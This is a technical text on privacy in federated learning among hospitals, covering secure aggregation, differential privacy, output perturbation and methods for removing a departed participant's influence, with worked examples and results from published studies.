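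## Protecting what is exchanged, and the cost in accuracy

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's message from the server and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Differential privacy adds noise to limit what the messages reveal about any one record or hospital, and it usually lowers the model's accuracy. The two methods address different risks, so a system may need both.

### Adding up messages that the server cannot read

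Secure aggregation masks participants' messages with random numbers that cancel when the messages are summed. Shao and colleagues trace it to a 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues, in which every pair of participants agrees on a random mask. One adds the mask to its message and the other subtracts it.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the values 12, 30 and 25 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, so 140 becomes 40. A and B agree on the mask 47, A and C on 81, and B and C on 36.

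| Hospital | Value | Calculation | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 + 47 + 81 = 140 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 − 47 + 36 = 19 | 19 |
| C | 25 | 25 − 81 − 36 = −92 | 8 |

The server adds 40, 19 and 8 and gets 67, which is the sum of 12, 30 and 25. It learns nothing about A's value from A's message alone, because for any value A could hold, some combination of masks would turn it into 40. Real protocols use a much larger modulus, and each pair of participants generates masks for millions of values from one short shared key.

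If C's connection fails after A and B have sent their messages, the masks 81 and 36 stay in the sum and make it useless. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) replaces the masks with shares. Each participant splits its value into random numbers that add up to it, and sends one to each of several intermediate servers. A could split 12 into 55, 90 and 67, which add up to 212, or 12 modulo 100. Each intermediate server adds the shares it receives from all participants and forwards only the total. An attacker would have to control all the intermediate servers to read A's value, but every participant has to send several messages instead of one.

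Both methods work whenever the server needs only a sum. For federated averaging, each hospital multiplies its weights by its number of images before masking them, and the server divides the total by 20,000. For FedMD, each hospital masks its 50,000 logits, and the server divides the total by ten. DS-FL works too, because the server sharpens the average after computing it.

Masking logits would block most of the server's attacks on output-sharing, because the server would see only the sum of the hospitals' logits. It needs a hospital's own logits to estimate that hospital's class shares, copy its model or compare its answer on a scan with the other hospitals' answers. From the sum, it could estimate only the class shares of the whole group.

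### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation does not change the result of training, so an attacker can still use the shared model to test whether particular data was used in training. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes this point about a system for pooling immune-cell measurements, and tests membership inference on both the released result and the intermediate messages. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measures leakage as the mutual information between a participant's data and the aggregated update.

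Secure aggregation makes it harder to tell whose record a model has learned. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), which describes a collaboration between pharmaceutical companies, notes that an attacker cannot attribute a record to one company as long as all of them take part in every round. If a company joins or leaves and the result of a membership test changes, the attacker can attribute the record to that company.

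Changes in participation can also expose whole updates. If the server knows who took part in each round and participants' updates are similar from round to round, each sum is one equation in a system that the server can solve approximately. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an earlier attack that uses least squares to solve this system for each participant's average update, then tests that update for membership. The paper reports more accurate results from recovering only a few features of the update rather than all of it. If the same ten hospitals take part in all 100 rounds, the server gets the same equation every time, which protects them against this attack.

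A malicious server can get around secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that the server can do this by sending different models to different participants. If it sends nine of ten hospitals a model that produces zero gradients on any data, the sum contains only the tenth hospital's update. The attack works with any number of participants. The hospitals could prevent it by comparing checksums of the models they receive before training. Under output-sharing the server does not set the hospitals' weights, so this attack does not apply, but the hospitals should still check that they all received the same public images.

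Secure aggregation also prevents the server from checking the messages. The robust averaging in Cronus compares the participants' predictions and discards outliers, which it cannot do if it sees only a sum. A hospital that sends values a thousand times too large could then ruin the average undetected. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* identifies only two robust methods that work with secure aggregation, and both require participants to send only the signs of their values. Hospitals therefore have to decide whether they distrust the server or each other more. Hospitals bound by a contract might reasonably choose secure aggregation, while an open network with unknown members has a greater need to filter outliers.

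### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one element. A randomized procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If $S$ is the set of results that lead an attacker to flag a record as a member, the inequality limits the attack's true-positive rate to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, an attack can find at most about 2.7 percent of members if ε is 1, 20 percent if ε is 3, and 99 percent if ε is 5. Real attacks usually find far fewer members than these limits allow.

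The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which changes each training step:

1. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch separately.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$. With $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.

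Clipping limits how much one record can change the sum, and the noise hides a change of that size. Anything computed from the trained model, including its logits on public images, has the same privacy guarantee.

This protects single records. To protect a whole participant, the system clips each hospital's entire update to length $C$ and adds noise to the sum of the updates. This hides everything about a hospital, including its case mix, but requires far more noise relative to what the hospitals send. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) protects records because it does not aim to hide who takes part. The same choice suits a hospital consortium whose membership is public, but the unit of protection should be the patient rather than the record, because a record-level ε can grow up to fivefold for someone with five scans.

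Secure aggregation can reduce the noise that this requires. Suppose the sum over ten hospitals needs noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the hospitals trust the server, it can add the noise itself. If they do not, each has to add noise of 1 to its own message, and the noise in the sum is about 3.2. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, so each hospital can add noise of 0.32 and the total still comes to 1. However, if nine hospitals cooperate to expose the tenth, they can subtract their own messages, leaving only the tenth hospital's noise of 0.32.

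### Why fewer numbers need less noise, and why that does not settle the matter

Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ on each of $d$ values has a length of about $s\sqrt{d}$. The table gives this length for the ten-hospital example when each hospital's message is clipped to length $C$ and $\sigma = 1$. For a single round, this value of $\sigma$ gives an ε of about 4.4 at a δ of 0.00001.

| Where the noise is | 11.2 million weights | 50,000 logits |
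|---|---|---|
| In the sum | 3,347 C | 224 C |
| In the average of 10 participants | 335 C | 22 C |
| In the average of 10,000 participants | 0.33 C | 0.02 C |

The noise vector on the weights is about 15 times as long as the one on the logits, because its length grows with the square root of the number of values and there are 224 times as many weights as logits. Chang and colleagues also argue for exchanging fewer values, partly because the error bounds of the usual robust averaging rules for weights grow at the same rate.

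The factor of 15 does not measure a difference in privacy, because ε depends on $\sigma$ and the number of rounds, not the number of values. It also does not predict accuracy, because much of the noise on millions of weights may fall in directions that barely change the model's predictions, while noise on logits goes directly into the targets the other hospitals train on.

With only ten participants, hiding a whole hospital's contribution requires far too much noise of either kind. Suppose the hospitals share probabilities. The ten probabilities for one image form a vector of length at most 1, so the probabilities for 5,000 images form a vector of length at most about 71. With $\sigma = 1$, the average over ten hospitals has a noise of about 7 on each probability, which lies between 0 and 1. Reducing this noise to 0.05 would take about 1,400 participants.

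Whether participants share weights or outputs, more rounds require more noise in each round to keep the same privacy guarantee. With Gaussian noise, 100 rounds need ten times as much noise per round as a single round.

Protecting single records takes less noise, but sharing logits then loses its advantage. In DP-SGD, clipping limits each record's effect on the weights at every step, but nothing comparable limits how much one record can change a trained network's answers on 5,000 images. The hospital can make its logits safe to send by adding noise during training, but that noise is added to the gradients of all 11.2 million weights, and sending only 50,000 logits does not reduce it.

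### What noisy training costs

Shi and colleagues tested DP-SGD with a clipping limit of 10 under output-sharing. They used DS-FL on CIFAR-10, with classes split almost evenly among ten participants. In the second round, they ran Co-op LiRA, which compares participants' outputs on the target record.

| Noise σ | ε | Accuracy | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 59.09% | 15.76% |
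| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 48.68% | 2.86% |
| 0.3 | Over 5,000 | 41.29% | 2.11% |
| 0.5 | Over 2,000 | 28.53% | 1.54% |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.34% | 1.29% |

The smallest amount of noise removed most of the attack's success and lowered accuracy by about 10 points. But its ε was above 10,000, which is no meaningful guarantee, since an attack can find nearly every member even when ε is 5. The result shows only that this attack failed against this model, probably because noise and clipping reduced overfitting, and an attack that uses other signals might still succeed. The ε probably overstates the leak, though, because the calculation assumes an observer who sees every noisy training step, while the server sees only logits.

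Adding noise may reduce accuracy enough to cancel the benefit of taking part. In the main tests by Shi and colleagues, participants with the same split of data reached 54.6 percent accuracy by training alone without noise, compared with 48.68 percent when they collaborated with the smallest amount of noise. The comparison is rough because the noisy models had been through only two rounds of collaboration. Chang and colleagues also found in 2019 that differentially private training gave lower accuracy than training alone.

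Shao and colleagues applied the same noisy training to both kinds of exchange, using a small convolutional network, a clipping limit of 1 and a $\sigma$ of 0.01. Accuracy fell from 66.8 to 61.2 percent for federated averaging and from 47.5 to 38.9 percent for FedMD, so sharing outputs did not reduce the accuracy lost to noise. FedMD also had less privacy to gain, because before the noise was added the membership attack was right only 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for federated averaging. Noise this small again gives no meaningful ε.

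Adding noise to shared gradients can also prevent reconstruction. Ren and Zhang trained a ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, using sigmoid activations, which make it vulnerable. They then attacked the gradients with CI-Net and other methods. The table gives the structural similarity between the reconstructed and original images.

| Defense | Accuracy | Similarity under CI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.95 |
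| DP-SGD, σ = 0.001 | 85.2% | 0.80 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 0.004 | 85.0% | 0.18 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 89.8% | 0.29 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.06 |

Ren and Zhang's own defense, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient and scales it so that the angle between the noisy and true gradients is always the same. The noisy gradient keeps its full component in the true direction, which explains the smaller loss of accuracy. NODE cannot have the same differential-privacy guarantee as DP-SGD, although Ren and Zhang claim to prove that it does. Because the noise is perpendicular to the true gradient $g$, the noisy gradient $g'$ always satisfies $g \cdot g' = \|g\|^2$. An attacker who suspects that a batch contained certain records can compute their gradient and check this equation, which would almost never hold for a different batch. NODE may protect against reconstruction and still allow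 an almost certain membership test.

Results at a meaningful ε mostly come from systems with many participants. *EFFEKT* (2026) adapts a large pretrained model using participants who each train only a limited number of parameters. On a collection of car photographs, with 500 rounds and one participant in ten active per round, accuracy fell as follows:

| ε | No noise | 50 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
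| Accuracy | 43.0% | 39.6% | 39.0% | 35.6% | 27.5% |

An ε of 10 lowered accuracy by 4 points, and an ε of 2.5 lowered it by more than 15. These ε values include extra protection from choosing participants at random, which holds against outsiders who do not know who took part in a round, but not against a server that does. The ten hospitals would not get this protection, because all of them take part in every round.

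Wei and colleagues list over 70 studies of differentially private federated learning, and these show the same dependence on scale. Several that protect single records used only ten participants, mostly with small networks, while those that protect whole participants usually had hundreds or more. In 2018, McMahan and colleagues trained a language model with up to 763,430 participants at an ε between 2.0 and 4.6, and in 2023, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with up to 9.9 million at an ε between 10 and 20. For ResNet-18, the hospitals' network, one of the smallest groups in a participant-level study was 500 participants, at an ε between 4 and 10. A consortium of ten hospitals can realistically hope to protect single records, but not to hide a whole hospital's data.

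A guarantee may also cover only the final model. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (2026) distills private models into a new one, and its federated version uses an ε of 10. The server can access the participants' models, so the noise protects patients from users of the new model but not from the server.

### Perturbing or reducing the outputs

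FedLP, the defense that Wan and colleagues propose against model copying, adds noise to the logits where it should mislead the server most. The hospital does not know the server's copy, so it assumes that the copy equals its own model from the previous round. In each round it proceeds as follows:

1. It draws one random number $Z$.
2. For each class in turn, it adds $Z$ to that class's logit on every public image and computes how much this would change the gradients that train the copy.
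3. It picks the class with the largest change and sends the logits with $Z$ added to that class alone.

The ten hospitals would each test ten classes per round. Wan and colleagues compared FedLP with plain Gaussian and Laplace noise on the logits, and measured privacy by how accurate the server's copy was. On handwritten digits, when the copy was 70 percent accurate, the hospital lost about 8 points less accuracy with FedLP than with plain noise.

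The trade-off is still poor. On house numbers, FedLP held the server's copy to about 61 percent accuracy but lowered the hospital's own model from 71 to about 59 percent, so the copy was still about as good as the hospital's model. FedLP also gives no differential-privacy guarantee, and the server could probably undo much of the perturbation. Because $Z$ is the same for every image, it shifts one class's average logit by exactly $Z$. If that average had been about 0.3 in earlier rounds and jumped to 1.8, the server could subtract 1.5 from every logit in the class. Wan and colleagues did not test a server that does this.

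Sending less information can work better than adding noise. In *Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023), participants send only the most likely class for each public image. The server takes a majority vote, and each participant adds the public images with the winning labels to its training data. For 5,000 images in ten classes, a participant's message shrinks from 200 kB to about 2.5 kB. The table gives results for five participants with evenly split data. The AUC measures the success of a membership attack on the messages.

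| What participants send | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUC | Chest X-ray accuracy | Chest X-ray AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 77% | 0.52 | 78% | 0.51 |
| Labels with noise | 76% | 0.51 | 75% | 0.51 |
| Probabilities | 70% | 0.61 | 78% | 0.63 |
| Weights | 77% | 0.73 | 74% | 0.76 |
| Weights with noise | 68% | 0.70 | 61% | 0.69 |

Sharing labels matched or beat the other exchanges in both privacy and accuracy, though Abourayya and colleagues acknowledge that their test may misjudge the risk for the most vulnerable records. When each participant held only a few classes, majority voting reached 63 percent accuracy, against 73 percent for federated averaging. Requiring near-unanimity closed the gap. Accuracy fell from 77 to 65 percent when the public images came from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10.

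The noisy rows list an ε of 0.1, but this is not a reliable guarantee for either the labels or the weights. For the labels, the researchers estimated how much one record can change the predictions by trying 100 altered datasets. With their worst-case bound, the same noise gives an ε of about 1.7. For the weights, an ε of 0.1 over the whole training run would limit any attack to an AUC of about 0.53, yet the attack reached 0.70, so the reported ε may cover only a single exchange. The noise on the labels reduced accuracy only slightly because it affects the result only when it changes the outcome of a vote.

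Sending probabilities instead of logits helps much less. The softmax removes only a constant added to every class's logit, so the logits (4, 2, 0) and (14, 12, 10) give the same probabilities. An attacker can recover everything else by taking logarithms. This fits the tests by Shi and colleagues, in which sending probabilities under Cronus weakened the distillation-based attack only slightly.

Other inexpensive changes affect the training or the amount of data sent.

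| Change | Effect on accuracy | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping of training images, federated averaging (Shao and colleagues) | 66.8% to 73.2% | Membership accuracy 65.5% to 53.5% |
| Two passes over the private data per round instead of six (Shi and colleagues) | Not reported | Members found 15.4% to 8.1% |
| 5,000 public images instead of 10,000 (Shi and colleagues) | Not reported | Members found 32.0% to 29.3% |
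| One exchange instead of 30 rounds, house numbers (Wan and colleagues) | 71.1% to 63.4% | Accuracy of the copy 71.3% to 62.5% |

Random cropping stands out because it improved both accuracy and privacy, by making the network less likely to memorize exact images. Chang and colleagues report a similar result for training that penalizes a model when an attacker can distinguish its training examples from other data. The penalty brought membership inference close to guessing with negligible loss of accuracy. Neither method guarantees privacy, but hospitals can use both whether they share weights or outputs.

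Exchanging only once protects hospitals much less than one might expect, because under output-sharing the distillation-based attack was strongest in the first round, when the logits reveal the most about individual records. A single exchange does reduce the noise that a formal privacy guarantee requires, and under weight-sharing it leaves the server no series of updates to compare.

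## Removing a participant whose weights were averaged in

When a hospital leaves a group that trains by federated averaging, no part of the shared model belongs to that hospital alone, because averaging has merged its contribution with everyone else's. Exact removal produces a model with the same distribution as one trained without the hospital. Approximate removal aims for a similar distribution, often without a proven limit on the difference. Researchers call both federated unlearning.

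### Why subtracting the updates fails

Suppose A, B and C train a model with a single weight, which starts at 0. A's data pull the weight toward 0, B's toward 3 and C's toward 9. In each round, every participant moves the weight halfway from its current value to its own target, and the server averages the results.

| Round | Weight at the start | A's update | B's update | C's update | New average |
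|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | +4.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | +0.5 | +3.5 | 3 |

C now withdraws. The server could subtract a third of the sum of C's updates, 4.5 and 3.5, from the weight, which leaves 0.33. It could instead average only the updates from A and B. Those averages are 0.75 in the first round and −0.25 in the second, for a total of 0.5. Retraining without C gives 1.125, because the first round takes the weight to 0.75 and the second adds 0.375, the average of A's new update of −0.375 and B's of +1.125.

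Both shortcuts give a weight that is too low because they remove C's updates but keep the updates A and B computed from a weight that C had raised. In round 2, A lowered its weight by 1 because C had helped raise the starting value to 2. Without C, A would have started from 0.75 and lowered its weight by only 0.375.

In real networks this error can make the model much less accurate. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, trained a small image network with 20 participants and then added up the remaining participants' recorded updates. The resulting model was 40.8 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with about 57 percent for a retrained model.

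In the one-weight example, if A and B continued training without C, each round would halve the distance to 1.5, the midpoint of their targets, and C's influence would fade. But a large network has many weight settings that fit the remaining data about equally well, so further training may not undo what the network learned from the departed participant. In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues had one of ten participants plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The trigger worked 94.7 percent of the time on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After the other nine participants continued training on clean data, it still worked 93.0 percent of the time.

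### What it costs to start again

The ten hospitals can always remove one member exactly by retraining from scratch without it. The other nine then train for 100 rounds, or 900 client-rounds (one client-round is one participant doing one round of local training), and send and receive about 81 GB of weights. They do all the work, and Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Federated Unlearning* that the remaining hospitals have no incentive to help the one that leaves.

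If the departing hospital joined late, the group can avoid some of the retraining by storing the common model from every round, which takes 4.5 GB. If the hospital joined in round 61, the server can go back to the model from round 60 and rerun 40 rounds with the other nine hospitals. This takes 360 client-rounds, and the removal is still exact. If the hospital took part from the first round, the only model it did not influence is the random starting point, so storing the models saves no retraining.

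The server could also keep every update from every hospital. At 44.8 MB each, 1,000 updates take about 45 GB. That much disk space is cheap, but the archive would give an attacker the data needed for gradient inversion and for membership tests that follow a participant over many rounds.

### Replaying stored updates

FedEraser, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses such an archive to rebuild the model more cheaply than by retraining:

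1. During training, the server stores every participant's update at regular intervals, for instance every second round.
2. After a withdrawal, it returns to the original starting weights and applies the other participants' first stored updates unchanged. The departed participant had not yet influenced them.
3. For each later stored round, the remaining participants train briefly from the rebuilt model and send new updates.
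4. The server gives each new update the length of the stored one, averages the results, adds the average to the rebuilt model and moves on to the next stored round.

If $U$ is the stored update and $\hat U$ the new one, step 4 computes

$$\tilde U = \|U\|\,\frac{\hat U}{\|\hat U\|}$$

The correction takes the distance to move from the stored update and the direction from the new one. In the one-weight example the result is still 0.5, because A's new update still points down and B's still points up. With many weights, directions can differ in far more ways, and the correction helps a lot. FedEraser reached 56.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, within about half a point of retraining.

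Liu and colleagues stored every second round and halved the usual local training, which should take a quarter of the time of retraining. On CIFAR-10 it took 751 seconds, compared with 3,010 for retraining. For the ten hospitals, these settings would mean storing 22 GB and running about 450 shortened client-rounds. The departed hospital does not have to be online, but all nine others do. There is no proof that the rebuilt model is close to a retrained one.

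### Subtracting, then repairing by distillation

Another approach accepts the damage that subtraction does and repairs it afterwards. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, proposed it, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues later tested it as a way to remove backdoors. The server keeps only a running sum of each participant's updates, which for ten hospitals comes to 448 MB. When participant $i$ of $N$ leaves after $K$ rounds, the server subtracts its share from the final model $M_K$:

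$$M' = M_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \Delta M_{t,i}$$

This calculation gave 0.33 in the example. Wu, Zhu and colleagues prefer it to averaging only the others' updates, which would enlarge each remaining update by a factor of $N/(N-1)$ and could add to the error. The server then trains the damaged model to match the original model's predictions on unlabeled public data, so no participant has to be online.

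On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet and ten participants, the subtraction cut accuracy from 78.3 to 26.6 percent. Distillation then raised it to 79.1 percent, slightly above the 77.8 percent that retraining reached. The subtraction also cut the backdoor's success rate from 94.7 percent to 0. The rate rose to 3.9 percent after distillation, compared with 4.3 percent after retraining.

These results make the method attractive for removing a malicious participant. They are weaker evidence that it protects privacy, because the teacher in the repair step is the original model, which still contains everything it learned from the departed participant. Wu, Zhu and colleagues argue that a backdoor cannot pass to the student if the public data do not contain the trigger. In a test on handwritten digits, the student did not acquire the backdoor when fewer than 10 percent of the public images contained the trigger.

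A student model can pick up what its teacher memorized, as in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, so a patient's data could leave traces in the repaired model. A backdoor test would miss these traces because they don't depend on a trigger.

The remaining participants can avoid this problem by doing the repair themselves. When they trained the damaged model further on their own data, it reached 78.8 percent accuracy with a backdoor success rate of 1.8 percent. This repair takes more time and requires the participants to be online.

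### Reversal by the departing participant

The departing participant still has the data that the group wants the model to forget. Halimi and colleagues have it reverse its own training, so the server does not have to store anything:

1. The departing participant works out the average of the other participants' latest models. It can do this alone, from the common model $w^T$ and its own last model $w_i^{T-1}$: $w_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{N-1}(N w^T - w_i^{T-1})$.
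2. Starting from $w_{\text{ref}}$, it changes the weights to increase the loss on its own data. Whenever the weights move further than a fixed distance $\delta$ from $w_{\text{ref}}$, it pulls them back to that distance.
3. It sends the result to the server, and the others train from there for a few rounds.

Step 2 needs the limit because the usual loss has no maximum, so the participant could otherwise keep raising it until the model was no better than a random one.

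The reference model still carries some of the departing participant's influence. In the one-weight example it is (3 × 3 − 5.5) / 2 = 1.75, the average of A's 1 and B's 2.5. This is above both the 1.125 that retraining gives and the 1.5 at which A and B would eventually settle, because A and B started the last round from a weight that C had pushed up. Steps 2 and 3 have to remove the remaining influence, and no theorem guarantees that they do.

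Halimi and colleagues tested the method with five and ten participants, evenly split data and a network of 1.7 million weights. They report 5 to 24 times less communication than retraining. The saving was smaller on handwritten digits, where one test needed 167 MB instead of 453 MB to reach the same accuracy, and another needed 566 MB instead of 1,039 MB. Backdoor and membership tests gave results similar to those for retraining.

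### Distillation on the departing participant's device

*FedQUIT* (Mora, Valerio and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reversal with a gentler form of training. The departing participant downloads the common model and computes the model's logits on its own images. For each image, it replaces the correct class's logit with the image's lowest logit and leaves the others unchanged. It then trains the model for one pass to match these edited predictions and returns it. The other participants then resume normal training.

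If the model gives an image logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct, the edited logits are 0, 2 and 0. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.867 to 0.107, while the ratio between the other two classes' probabilities stays the same. Those ratios contain much of what the model learned from all participants, so preserving them limits the loss of accuracy. When Mora and colleagues flattened them, the model lost more accuracy.

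They also prove that a small step toward the edited predictions raises the loss on the departing participant's data, and that the weights move only a bounded distance. The bound limits the damage to the model but does not show that the participant's influence is gone, since unchanged weights would also satisfy it.

Mora and colleagues compared the methods in a set-up close to the hospital example, with ten participants, ResNet-18 and 200 rounds, but on CIFAR-100. The remaining participants trained until test accuracy matched that of a retrained model. In the accuracy columns, the best result is the one closest to the retrained model's.

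| Method | Accuracy on the departed participant's data, even split | Same, uneven split | Traffic, even split | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 79.8% | 62.9% | – | – |
| Retraining | 58.0% | 33.5% | 162 GB | 45 MB |
| FedEraser | 59.5% | 35.7% | 162 GB | 90 GB |
| Reversal (Halimi and colleagues) | 72.8% | 37.4% | 9.9 GB | 494 MB |
| FedQUIT | 59.4% | 34.6% | 8.2 GB | 45 MB |

FedEraser removed the participant well, but because participants made only one local pass per round and the server kept the updates from every round, it saved only half of the computation and no communication. Reversal did much worse on evenly split data than Halimi and colleagues' own tests suggest. Immediately afterward, the model's test accuracy was 1 percent, the same as guessing among 100 classes, and the recovery then restored much of what the model was supposed to forget. After FedQUIT's single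 pass, test accuracy was 25.5 percent, and about ten rounds of normal training brought it back. If the hospitals also needed about ten rounds, a removal would take about 91 client-rounds instead of 900.

FedQUIT's results are good but not identical to those of retraining. With an even data split, a membership attack correctly classified 60.6 percent of the departed participant's records, against 55.6 percent for the retrained model. The model that the participant returns may also give unusually poor predictions on the removed records. In a test on Shakespeare's text, its accuracy on them was 49.1 percent before recovery, while a retrained model reached 58.6 percent. Anyone who saw the model before recovery might identify the removed records from these poor predictions.

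With uneven data, all the approximate methods in the table came closer to retraining except FedEraser, whose gap grew slightly. With even data, the departing participant's images resemble everyone else's, so forgetting them conflicts with remembering the rest. However, a theoretical analysis also titled *Federated Unlearning* (2024) proves a lower bound on how well a group can remove a participant in a given number of rounds, and this bound gets worse as the remaining participants' data differ more. It also proves that a group cannot have both effective removal and stable performance if the best models with and without the participant are far apart.

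Reversal and FedQUIT both work only if the departing participant is online, is willing to help and still has its data. A hospital that has closed, or that the others expelled for sending bad updates, will not meet those conditions.

A hospital that stays in the group but has to delete some patients' records can use FedQUIT on those records alone. When Mora and colleagues removed 1 percent of one participant's data, the final accuracy on the removed records was 56.7 percent, compared with 55.0 percent after retraining, and FedQUIT used about 1 GB of traffic instead of the 180 GB needed for retraining. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined Federated Unlearning*, skip the recovery rounds by training on the kept and deleted records at once. They train the model to match the original model and the true labels on the kept records, and a randomly initialized network on the deleted ones.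 They tested this mainly by deleting whole categories of data.

### Exact removal through stable training

An exact method that takes less work than retraining has to prepare during training for withdrawals. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, do this by making sure that most participants never take part. In their method, FATS, the server draws $K$ of the $M$ participants at random for each of $R$ rounds, and may draw the same one more than once. If the server never drew a participant who withdraws, the model stays as it is. Otherwise, the server returns to the model from just before the participant's first round and reruns the remaining rounds without that participant.

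The result is exact because, if the server never drew the departing participant, its draws have the same distribution as if it had chosen from the others all along. The same is true of every round before the participant was first drawn, so the server has to replace only the rounds from that point on.

Retraining is rare if the training is stable, meaning that removing one participant barely changes the distribution of possible outcomes. The total variation distance measures this change. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. For FATS this distance is at most

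$$\rho = \frac{K R}{M}$$

which also limits the chance that a withdrawal leads to retraining. With 100,000 phones and 100 rounds of 100 phones each, $\rho$ is 0.1, so at least nine withdrawals in ten cost nothing. With ten hospitals that all take part in 100 rounds, the formula gives 100. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless, and every withdrawal leads to retraining. To bring $\rho$ below 1, the ten hospitals together could do fewer than ten client-rounds in the entire training.

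The same problem arises when a single patient asks for deletion. FATS also limits how often it uses each record, but the hospitals use every image in every round.

Tao and colleagues tested FATS on six datasets, with up to 3,550 participants. Before any removal, it was about as accurate as federated averaging. On handwriting from those 3,550 participants, removing one took less than half as long as retraining, even at the least favorable setting. The server needs only a list of who took part. If it also stores the common model from each round, it can avoid restarting from the beginning. A withdrawn participant does not have to be online.

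The idea comes from *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021), which shows that unlearning is exact even when the loss is not convex, as in deep networks. *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to training that estimates gradients from loss values alone. It defines stability for the final model only, whereas Tao and colleagues also require the stored intermediate results to match. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes another exact method, Exact-Fun, which stabilizes training by rounding the values participants work with.

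### Networks without a server

In a ring, there is no common model to correct, and averaging between neighbors spreads the departing hospital's influence across ten different models. If hospital 1 adds a gradient to its weights, one round of averaging leaves a third of it with each of hospitals 10, 1 and 2. After two rounds, hospital 1 holds three-ninths of the gradient, its neighbors two-ninths each, and hospitals 3 and 9 one-ninth each. After 20 rounds, every hospital holds between 8.7 and 11.3 percent of it.

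Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use this evening-out to avoid storing any history. They treat each participant's influence as equally spread, which is accurate for old contributions but not for those from the last few rounds. To delete some of its records, a participant proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a correction that estimates how the trained weights would change without those records.
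2. It adds Gaussian noise to the correction and sends it to its neighbors, who forward it until everyone has it.
3. Each of the $N$ participants adds $1/N$ of the correction to its own weights.

The correction in step 1 is

$$x^{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n-m}\, H^{-1} \sum_{\text{deleted}} \nabla F(x)$$

for a participant that deletes $m$ of its $n$ records. At the end of training, the gradients of all the records cancel out, so deleting some leaves the rest out of balance. The sum measures this imbalance. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the remaining records curves, and so how far the weights have to move to restore the balance.

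To remove a whole participant $c$, the paper uses the correction $\frac{1}{N-1}H^{-1}\nabla f_c(x)$, where $f_c$ is that participant's average loss and $H$ is the average curvature of the others' losses. Suppose A, B and C had trained until the weight settled at 4, the average of their targets 0, 3 and 9. If each loss is half the squared distance to the target, C's gradient at 4 is −5 and the curvature is 1. The correction is −5/2, which takes the weight to 1.5, where A and B would settle alone. But in the paper's procedure the others then apply the correction as in step 3, which would multiply it by a further 1/3 and leave the weight at 3.17. Anyone who implements the method for whole participants should check this scaling.

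The guarantee is approximate removal with a proven bound. The bound has the same form as differential privacy, but it limits the difference between the model after removal and one retrained without the deleted records. The noise required to delete $m$ of $n$ records grows in proportion to $(m/n)^2$, so deleting 10 percent takes 100 times as much noise as deleting 1 percent.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and training must have reached that point. Influence between neighbors must be symmetric, and all participants must hold the same number of records. Wu, Tao and colleagues describe the result for whole participants as a corollary but omit its proof, and they leave deep networks to future work.

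Their experiments include a deep network anyway. With ten participants in a ric ring who each deleted 10 percent of their data, ResNet-18 reached 55.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.0 percent for retraining. With uneven data, it reached 45.1 percent, compared with 51.7. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, which fits the convexity assumption much better, the corrected model did as well as the retrained one. Including one round of further training, the method took about 97 percent less time than retraining. The full matrix $H$ would take about 500 terabytes for ResNet-18, so the researchers used an approximation whose memory use is proportional to the number of weights.

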